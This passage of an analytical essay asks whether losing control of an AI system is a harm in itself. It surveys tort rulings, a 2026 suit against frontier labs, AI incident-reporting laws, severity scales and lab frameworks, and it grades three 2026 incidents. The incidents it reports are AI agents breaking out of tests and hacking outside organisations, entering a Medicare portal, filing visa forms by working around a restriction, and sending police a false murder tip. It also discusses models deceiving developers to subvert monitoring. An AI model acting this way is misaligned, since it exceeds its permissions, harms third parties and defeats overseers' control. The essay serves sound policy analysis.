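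The House of Lords ended these awards in *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007). The employers had admitted negligence, so the only issue was damage. The workers argued that the plaques, the risk of future disease and the anxiety together amounted to damage, even if none did alone. The judges disagreed. Lord Hoffmann described damage as "being worse off, physically or economically", and a harmless change in the body, a risk of disease and worry about that risk did not meet that description. A worker who later became ill could still sue.

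This ruling contradicts the risk-harm view, though the judges were deciding what negligence law should compensate, not what makes a life go worse. The Scottish Parliament passed an Act in 2009 that allowed people to sue over plaques again, and Northern Ireland followed in 2011. In England, the government offered £5,000 to people who had started claims before the Lords ruled, but it didn't change the law, so people there still can't sue over plaques.

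*Dryden v Johnson Matthey* (2018) gives more support to the option-value view. Workers at factories making catalytic converters had become sensitised to platinum salts because their employer failed to clean the premises properly. They had no symptoms and would never develop any if they avoided the salts, but avoiding them meant giving up their old jobs. The Supreme Court ruled that they had suffered an injury. Unlike the men with plaques, they had lost the ability to do something they could do before. The loss also cost them wages, though, so the case doesn't show that an option can matter just because it is open.

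The US Constitution lets federal courts hear only real disputes. Judges take this to mean that people who sue must show they have suffered or are about to suffer a concrete injury before they can argue about damages. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion credit report flagged his name as a possible match with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and it had put similar alerts in the files of 8,184 other people.

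In *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that most of a group of 8,185 people couldn't sue TransUnion for damages over false alerts in their credit files. A jury had awarded each of them about $984 in statutory damages and over $6,300 in punitive damages, and an appeal court had reduced the punitive part. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 people to businesses, which the court compared to defamation, so they could sue. Nobody outside the company had seen the other 6,332 people's alerts during the period in question, and Justice Kavanaugh compared this to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer.

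The 6,332 also argued that their reports had been at risk of being sent out. Kavanaugh answered that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can justify a court order to prevent the harm, but it can't justify damages unless exposure to the risk caused a separate harm, such as distress. Most of the group had apparently not known about the alerts. His answer closely resembles the consequence view, on which people have good reason to prevent danger but are owed nothing for a danger that has passed without causing harm.

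Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that courts had traditionally let people sue over the violation of a right that belonged to them personally, even without further injury. Congress had given each consumer a right to accurate handling of their file, and TransUnion had violated it. On this reasoning, a legislature could let people sue over loss of control of an AI system by giving them a right to that control.

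### The suit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. They want to stop the companies before a catastrophe. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they asked for an order barring each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best it had on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

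The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and lets plaintiffs base claims on violations of other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, recursive self-improvement, developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares.

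Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mostly treats lost control as harmful through its consequences, although one of the five practices concerns control alone. It opens with incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems, which it calls "loss of control" events, and says that frontier systems are already "causing harm". It then turns to cyberattacks, biological weapons and human extinction, and quotes the companies' executives on the danger. Its introduction presents lost control as the reason to expect these disasters, and does not argue that people are worse off just because nobody can reliably direct the machines.

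The rule on who may sue gives the plaintiffs little reason to argue that. Since 2004, a private party suing under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it complains about. Neither a loss of self-government nor a small share in the risk of extinction would meet that requirement. EconoTimes reports that the plaintiffs respond to it by saying that Irreplaceable Education Fund had to move resources from other work to deal with the risks of AI.

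That may be enough to let Irreplaceable sue. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let the California Medical Association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to a policy that threatened its mission. Irreplaceable would have to show that it did something similar, and that it wasn't simply preparing to sue. But a judge could accept that the charity had lost resources without deciding whether losing control of AI harms anybody else. Private plaintiffs also can't win damages under this law, so the case can't put a price on lost control as the Facebook judgment did.

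The nuisance argument faces a similar obstacle. A private party can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it suffers in a way the general public does not. If humanity loses control of AI, almost everyone shares that loss, which makes it harder for any one person to sue over it. A public prosecutor does not face this requirement. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT and in September asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing.

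Even if the nonprofits are allowed to sue, they must justify the order they want. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks it will be much harder to show that a court may suspend a whole category of technology. He also objects that they tend to treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. Engineers can't fully predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either, but they can often test and monitor them well enough to manage the danger.

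The plaintiffs have a good reply to the suggestion that they should wait for an injury, as the workers with pleural plaques had to. A worker who gets cancer can sue an employer or its insurer, but after a large enough disaster nobody might be able to pay, and after extinction nobody would be left to claim. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is a strong reason for courts or legislatures to act early, but it is still an argument from consequences.

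As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the suit and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Why courts are poor guides to the value of control

When judges award damages for lost control alone, they usually choose a modest round figure, such as €100 for a phone number or £15,000 for an unplanned child. These small awards don't show that control has little value in itself, because judges may be limiting the total paid across many claims. If each of the 533 million people in the Facebook case could claim €100, the total would be more than €53 billion. Judges who fear a large number of claims can also refuse them all, as in *Rothwell*, and a refusal doesn't show how much each person lost either.

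Judges also worry about proof. Anyone can claim to have felt powerless, and the claim is harder to check than a broken rib, which shows up on an X-ray. The Cologne judges complained that claimants were describing the feeling in identical wording. If a court awards a fixed sum for lost control, it doesn't have to question thousands of people about their feelings, which is useful even if the judges privately think that only the feelings matter.

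The successful claimants also had a legal right to the control they lost. The GDPR gives people rights over their data, and the law on consent gives patients a say over what surgeons do to them. Most people have no such right over a company's AI system, so a court could dismiss their claim without asking whether the loss was bad for them. Because the rulings depend on these legal rights, they are also weaker evidence for the self-determination view. Legislators may have created the rights because they thought control valuable in itself, or because data leaks often lead to theft.

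Courts also ignore many things that plainly make people worse off. Until 1971, a woman in England whose fiancé broke off their engagement could sue him for breach of promise. Parliament abolished the claim, although a broken engagement presumably hurt just as much afterwards.

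## How AI laws and severity scales treat loss of control without damage

Courts deal with a loss of control only after somebody sues, but legislators can decide beforehand which failures of control a company has to prevent or report, and several have done so since 2025. Researchers and AI companies have also published scales for grading the severity of incidents. These laws and scales are better evidence of what counts as an incident than of what counts as a harm, because a government may want to hear about an event that hurt nobody. Aviation regulators, for example, collect reports of near misses without assuming that a near miss harms the passengers.

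### American state laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires companies that train the largest AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury
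- harm results when a catastrophic risk materialises
- there is a loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways, including by evading the control of its developer or user. Evading control is therefore a possible cause of the catastrophe, which consists of deaths, injuries or property damage.

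SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, but it clearly doesn't treat the loss alone as an incident. It requires an injury, though one as minor as a broken finger would be enough. Property damage counts only above $1 billion. If an AI that nobody could stop wrecked $900 million of machinery without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the company would apparently have nothing to report under this law.

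Only the clause on deception can apply when there is no damage, and it covers concealment rather than loss of control. Suppose one model disables its monitoring by trickery and engineers shut it down a minute later, while another openly ignores every stop command for a month. If nobody gets hurt, only the first can be a critical safety incident, although people lost far more control over the second. This is hard to justify if losing control is bad in itself. It makes more sense if legislators wanted early warning of disasters, since a model that hides what it is doing is harder to catch next time. The word "demonstrates" also suggests that the incident matters as evidence of danger. On the risk-harm view, exposure to the danger would matter whether or not anything had demonstrated it.

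SB 53 does deal with lost control in other ways. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and the plan must cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades its oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend annual updates to some of the law's definitions, but not to the definition of "critical safety incident".

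New York's legislature first passed a much broader definition in the RAISE Act of June 2025, which required large developers to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours. The New York State Senate's text of the bill, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, the escape of its weights, and the critical failure of any technical or administrative control. None of these had to cause damage or involve deception. The incident only had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. A stop command that failed openly could therefore have qualified.

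The governor negotiated changes to the Act before signing it that December, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended version replaces the broad definition with California's four kinds of incident, almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Developers still have 72 hours to report, but the duty doesn't begin until 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). Illinois has adopted essentially the same definition in SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027.

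In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, consider whether the state laws would require a company to report such an event. They conclude that only the deception clause could apply, and they are unsure whether each part of it is met. The models may simply have used every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide anything. The test was meant to draw out hacking skills, but not an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy, because the hack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found that by the end of November no breakout had clearly met the states' definition.

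Arnold and Llerena think that loss of control should be reportable even if it does no harm. They point out that a law requiring reports only of mass casualties would mostly give a government information it already had. Officials also often can't judge whether an incident shows that a model has become more dangerous until they have read the report. These are good arguments for the broader definition, and someone who thinks loss of control matters only for its consequences can accept both. Arnold and Llerena come closer to the self-determination view when they describe governments' ignorance of unreleased models as a problem "as much about democratic governance as it is about safety".

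### Defining loss of control by behaviour

In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took another approach. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely various AI incidents are. One is a "loss-of-control scenario", and Stix and colleagues quote the definition. It covers an AI system that does any of the following:

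- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that people have set
- alters its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last of the seven items mentions harm, so the list is most naturally read as counting the other six without any damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also attaches the harm only to the last item when it paraphrases the bill. The word "otherwise" still leaves some room to argue that all seven have to be harmful.

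On the natural reading, the bill is the clearest American example of a text that counts loss of control without damage. But its definition also covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when its user asked for 100, which is contrary to its instructions but reduces nobody's self-government. The definition also misses most passive loss of control. If a lending model follows its instructions perfectly at a bank where nobody remembers how to judge a loan, the definition doesn't apply. The bill therefore gives little support to the self-determination view, under which the bank's position is more worrying than the chatbot's. The bill also has officials estimate how likely these events are, which they could do without deciding whether the events are harmful in themselves.

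### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

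- someone dies or becomes seriously ill or injured
- critical infrastructure suffers a "serious and irreversible disruption" to its "management or operation"
- somebody breaches EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

Most of these results are damage, but two need not be. The city's water supply kept operating perfectly after its operators lost control, but if "management" includes the power to give instructions, its management was disrupted. It is doubtful that this disruption was irreversible, since the city eventually retired the system. The drafters probably had blackouts and burst mains in mind, but their wording is broad enough to include a city that can't direct its own waterworks.

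Infringing fundamental rights can be a wrong even when it leaves nobody worse off. A hiring system that unlawfully rejected women could cause a serious incident even if every one of them found a better job. EU law protects personal data, but it gives nobody a fundamental right to control an AI system. A model that escaped and read patients' medical files might therefore cause a serious incident by reading the files, not by escaping.

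The Act also has rules for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in water supplies. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. A water-supply component built without one would break this rule even if it worked perfectly. But the rule is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the button is a safeguard against those risks. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, which leaves little room for the view that a risk is already a harm.

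The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) covers only high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. Providers of those models have to rely mainly on the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which signatories have to assess and reduce before anything goes wrong. One feature it associates with such risks is that their effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, which fits the option-value view.

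The Code's reporting deadlines come closest to treating loss of control as an incident even when it causes no damage. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company. If a model did that and then did nothing else, the company would still have to report it, and would have less time to do so than if the model had killed someone. The shorter deadline seems to reflect urgency more than severity, because an escaped model may do something worse later and a quick report could help people stop it.

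The Code also refers to "near misses", which the Act never mentions. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training company's blog, Hennis (2026) explains that a near miss can lead a company to reassess its whole safety framework, though companies only have to report serious incidents. The term "near miss" implies that the bad result is the one that was avoided.

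OpenAI has reported at least one incident that may not have met the Act's definition. Hennis writes that in September 2026 the Commission confirmed receiving a serious-incident report about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Fischer and Presta describe a report about the Hugging Face hack. These may be separate reports, but all three writers find it unclear whether the Act required one. Hennis points out that in the wiki case nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a dormant wiki with agents' messages hardly counts as serious harm to property.

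The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance isn't binding. OpenAI may have reported the incident only out of caution. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the company had just publicly acknowledged that it should disclose more. Its decision to report is therefore weak evidence that losing control of an AI without damage legally counts as a serious incident.

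The Commission may soon test a different part of the Act. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. In October, the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent these requests and was assessing the replies.

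Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, and in a case about risk assessment it would not have to prove that anyone suffered damage. But such a fine doesn't imply that the risk was itself a harm, just as a court can fine a driver for speeding on an empty road without supposing that the driver owes anyone compensation.

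Even that case might fail, because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. MLex (2026) explains that real-world testing falls outside this exemption, and that it is unclear which rule applies when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test. If the exemption applies, a company could lose control of its most powerful unreleased model without breaking any of these rules, because the exemption depends on the model's stage of development and not on whether anybody was worse off.

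### Putting a price on lost control

Laws mostly specify which events a company must report, while severity scales are meant to rate how bad an event was. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, includes the most explicit numerical scale.

Stix and colleagues searched 130 works on AI risk for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a bad outcome. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including the EU Code's and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's. They then kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to price in dollars. Half of the prices came from published estimates and the rest from their own rough calculations. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others involve pandemics, war, cyberattacks, economic disruption, manipulation and failures of infrastructure.

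They converted each price into a score with this formula:

severity = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The formula gives a score of 100 to a cost of $550 trillion, the figure used for extinction. Each tenfold rise in cost adds about 6.8 points. A cost of $1 scores 0, $1.4 billion scores 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71.

An event that costs nothing has no score, because zero has no logarithm. Stix and colleagues label the bottom of their chart $0, so they may have meant such events to score 0. If an unstoppable water system saved the city money, its cost would be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm either.

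Stix and colleagues divide the scale into three. An event below $1.4 billion is a "deviation", which they don't count as loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control is worse but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in extinction. The $1.4 billion boundary is the $1 billion threshold for cyberattacks on data from a 2011 American government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. The same assessment set a threshold of only $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which seems a closer match for an AI that runs a waterworks. With that threshold, adjusted in the same way, loss of control would begin at about 55 instead of 62.

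They argue that the literature supports excluding deviations, since none of the 12 scenarios falls below the boundary. But they had already removed every scenario they couldn't price, any positive outcome of lost control, and human disempowerment, because its nature is too uncertain. A scenario in which people lost control and suffered no damage was very unlikely to remain after these exclusions, so its absence from the chart is not evidence of whether researchers would call it a loss of control.

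Their second argument is that the EU Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market. They consider a coding agent that deleted a company's database against instructions, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In both cases people failed to direct a system reliably, but neither failure had much effect on the European economy. This is a better reason for excluding small failures from the Code, but it doesn't exclude a large failure that does no damage, such as losing the power to direct the software behind every bank in Europe.

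The scale is also supposed to measure persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Part of this is how hard it would be to stop the AI from doing anything else that people don't want, which is close to a measure of how much control they have lost. But Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity, so each scenario gets the same score on both. A system that ignored its operators for a weekend and one that nobody could ever recall would score the same if neither did any damage. A separate measure of persistence would have been much more useful to the option-value view.

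The top level of the scale is an existential catastrophe, described as the point at which humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense". Yet its economic cost is estimated as if humanity had gone extinct. If people permanently lost control over their future but stayed healthy and rich, that would fit the description without costing the economy anything.

Lost control can be given a price. Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 for one Facebook user affected by a data leak. At that rate, the losses of everyone in the leak would together score about 73, more than the least costly scenario on the chart. The method could therefore include lost control, but Stix and colleagues counted only costs that economists usually estimate. They acknowledge that economic impact is an imperfect measure and suggest human wellbeing as an alternative. Whether lost control would count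 on that measure depends on whether self-government is part of wellbeing.

### Warnings, hazards and rights

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, grades loss of control by warning signs rather than in money. It borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts watch for seven signs, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and set a warning level according to where the signs appear and how often. The Institute refers to five levels but lists six, numbered from 0 to 5.

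At level 1 the signs appear only in research, at level 2 in isolated cases in real use, and at level 3 in consistent patterns across several real uses. None of these levels requires damage. Measurable harm first becomes a criterion at level 4, along with widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment, and three or more signs in one case. The summary doesn't make clear whether level 4 requires all of these or only one. If one is enough, a model that strategically concealed its actions could reach level 4 without harming anyone.

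Level 5 combines a fundamental compromise of control, corrective measures that don't work, and harm at scale. An AI that governed a country well but that nobody could correct would meet only the first two conditions, and the scale has no obvious place for it. That is reasonable for a warning system, which is meant to help people avoid the harm that losing control could cause. All seven signs also concern what AI systems do, so a society that slowly forgot how to run its own institutions might stay at level 0.

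In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published definitions that separate AI hazards from AI incidents, as engineers separate hazards from losses. An AI *incident* is an event that leads to harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, damage to property or communities, or a violation of human rights. An AI *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The city's failed stop command would be a hazard from the day it failed, and an incident only if the water made somebody ill.

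But the inclusion of human rights could change how an AI takeover of a whole country is classified. The two main United Nations human rights treaties of 1966 begin by declaring that all peoples have the right of self-determination, and one of them also gives citizens a right to take part in public affairs. If an AI system took over a government and ran it well, a lawyer could argue that it had violated these rights and so caused an incident, even if nobody was injured or lost money. The argument is much weaker for a waterworks, because residents could still vote for a council that controlled everything else. The treaties were also written with empires and dictators in mind, and a court might hesitate to apply them to software.

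MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rates damage and political harm on the same severity scale. It asked experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at each of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, between 2025 and 2030. The levels are defined for ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, human and civil rights, and democratic norms. "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" ranks as catastrophic, alongside more than a million deaths. The breakdown of democratic institutions ranks as severe, alongside mass casualties.

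An event can reach the highest level of this scale without killing or impoverishing anybody, which is the strongest support for the self-determination view in any of the published scales. But the category concerns the loss of democracy, whatever causes it. If a company can't stop its own software, democracy carries on as before, and the loss of control scores as negligible. The experts also weren't told to imagine an authoritarian government that treated people well, so they may have expected a collapse of democracy to bring prisons and poverty.

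The levels are too coarse to show how the researchers weighed one kind of harm against another. A privacy breach affecting more than a million people counts as severe, so the Facebook leak would rank alongside hundreds of thousands of deaths. In the financial categories, severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones begin at $100 billion. Losses between those figures have no level, and the lowest-cost scenario on Stix and colleagues' chart is one of them.

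MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* applies a version of the same scale to real events. A language model reads reports from a public database and rates each incident in 13 categories, which now include psychological harm and damage to people's ability to tell what is true. The lowest rating covers both trivial harm and no reported harm, so a harmless loss of control would get the same rating as one that caused trivial harm. The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over many events. Its example is lost jobs, but it would also miss a gradual loss of control.

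### Company thresholds

AI companies set thresholds for a different purpose, which is to decide what dangerous abilities call for extra safeguards before a model causes an incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used similar figures to define catastrophic risk. These figures are far above the 50 people and $1 billion in SB 53. On Stix and colleagues' scale, $1 billion scores 61 and $200 billion scores 77.

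OpenAI's framework prioritized biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. It listed autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards as areas for further research, and had no separate category for loss of control. To be prioritized, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm had to be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last condition gives some weight to whether people could change course afterwards. But a loss of self-government is hard to measure, so even a permanent one might not qualify.

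Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gave control a more central role. Stix and colleagues cite it as an example of a company assessing abilities that could help a model "undermine human control". A model crosses one of the framework's thresholds when the company can no longer rule this out without extra safeguards. The threshold isn't defined by deaths or dollars, so a model could cross it without anyone predicting what would happen after people lost control. Still, the framework as a whole is meant to prevent severe harm, and nothing in it suggests that Google DeepMind would object to losing control of a model that was certain to behave well.

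### Which view each text fits

None of these texts explicitly adopts one of the four views, so we can place them only by asking which view best explains their wording. The consequence view explains most of it. But this is weaker evidence that the drafters held that view than it seems, because they mainly wanted to prevent disasters and needed thresholds that a company could apply and a regulator could check. Deaths and financial losses suit such thresholds better than a loss of self-government does. A legislator who valued control in itself might have written SB 53 in much the same way.

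| Text | How it treats lost control without damage | View it fits |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws that copy it | A reportable incident only if the model deceived its developer and showed a greater risk of catastrophe | Consequence |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed | A reportable incident if failed controls or autonomous behaviour showed a greater risk | Consequence, or possibly risk-harm |
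| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A scenario whose likelihood officials should evaluate | Consequence in its purpose; its wording also allows self-determination |
| EU AI Act | Possibly a serious incident, if it disrupts the management of infrastructure or infringes fundamental rights | Mainly consequence, with some room for self-determination |
| EU Code of Practice | A systemic risk to assess and reduce; reportable if a model copies itself out | Consequence and option-value |
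| Stix and colleagues' scale | No score | Consequence |
| Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels | A warning, up to level 3 and perhaps level 4 | Consequence |
| OECD definitions | A hazard, or an incident if it violates human rights | Consequence, and self-determination where a people loses its say |
| MIT FutureTech's survey scale and MIT's tracker | Negligible, unless rights or democracy suffer | Consequence and self-determination |
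| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Not a category of severe harm | Consequence, with some weight on option-value |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Outside its definition of catastrophic risk | Consequence |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | The ability to undermine control calls for safeguards | Consequence; its threshold also allows self-determination |

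## Grading the same incidents under each view

In three incidents between May and August 2026, AI models used real government websites in ways their developers had not intended. The incidents caused very little damage, but the authorities took all three seriously. They get different grades under the four views, and the grades differ even more for the city's unstoppable water supply.

### A break-in, twenty visa forms and a false tip

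On 18 June, a model OpenAI was still training got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the model opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI meant the model only for internal use and had not given it the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

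OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities in September through a general email address, as Gibson reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the notice to 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in, and reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records.

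Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public on 23 September. The next day his deputy, Richard Marles, called it "completely unacceptable" and said the government would look into whether it had broken Australian law, as 齐 and 聂 of the Chinese news agency Xinhua report in *OpenAI就其智能体擅访澳医保数据致歉* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

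In the second incident, Anthropic asked a Claude model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nothing had compromised its systems, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

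The third incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, a supposed recollection of "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

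The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. The department learned of the tip only on 7 October, when Anthropic contacted it. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families," it said in a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic said the incidents it reported had "minimal real-world impact". It considered the models' behaviour much less severe than in four earlier incidents, when Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. It still switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

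The White House reacted more strongly. Its AI task force told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. The task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, though Aydogan notes that it named no penalties. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted the directive, which was the task force's first "action". So an incident that did almost no damage changed what the government asked of a whole industry.

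### Whether anyone lost control

In all three incidents, people lost control only in a limited sense. None of the published accounts describes a model resisting an attempt to switch it off. But the developers had failed to direct their models reliably, and they couldn't correct behaviour they didn't know about.

The false tip is the most doubtful case. Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic says that most of the behaviour it reported was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. The visa applications fit that description well, but Haiku had no obvious restriction to work around and was doing a poorly specified task badly.

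Three US agencies published voluntary guidance in October that separates these cases. As Hoefer describes it, a "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, or the operator's means of oversight, whether or not those actions affect anyone outside the company. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. The tip might not qualify, although it could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

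The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. In such a case, people narrowly avoid a failure of control, whether or not it would have led to damage. Someone who thought losing control was bad in itself might well define a near miss this way, but so might an engineer who wanted the earliest possible warning of trouble.

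### What the anger was about

Officials who are angry about an incident that did almost no damage may object to the loss of control itself. But they could also be angry about trespass, late disclosure or the danger of something worse.

Officials' clearest complaint was about late disclosure. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Australian officials were furious about the months of delay. The Philadelphia police called the delay in their case "unacceptable". The delay was 84 days in Australia and 81 in Philadelphia.

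In both cases, most of that time passed before the developer noticed anything. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police within about two weeks. OpenAI took about a month to notify Australia once it knew, and later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation, as Fischer and Presta report. So the complaint about delay is partly a complaint about control, because a company that doesn't know for two months what its model did on a government website can't have been supervising it closely.

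Marles's promise to check whether the breach was illegal suggests that he also saw it as trespass. The breach resembles Ripstein's nap in a stranger's bed, since the model went where it had no right to be and apparently left everything as it was. But trespass doesn't require any loss of control. If OpenAI's engineers had ordered the model into the portal and controlled its every step, Australians would surely have been angrier. Losing control is therefore more like an excuse for trespass than part of what makes it wrong.

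Some of the concern was about the future. Albanese responded to OpenAI's apology by saying of AI's risks that "we've seen those risks exposed". The Philadelphia police asked technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Both treated the incident as evidence of what AI systems might do next, which fits the consequence view.

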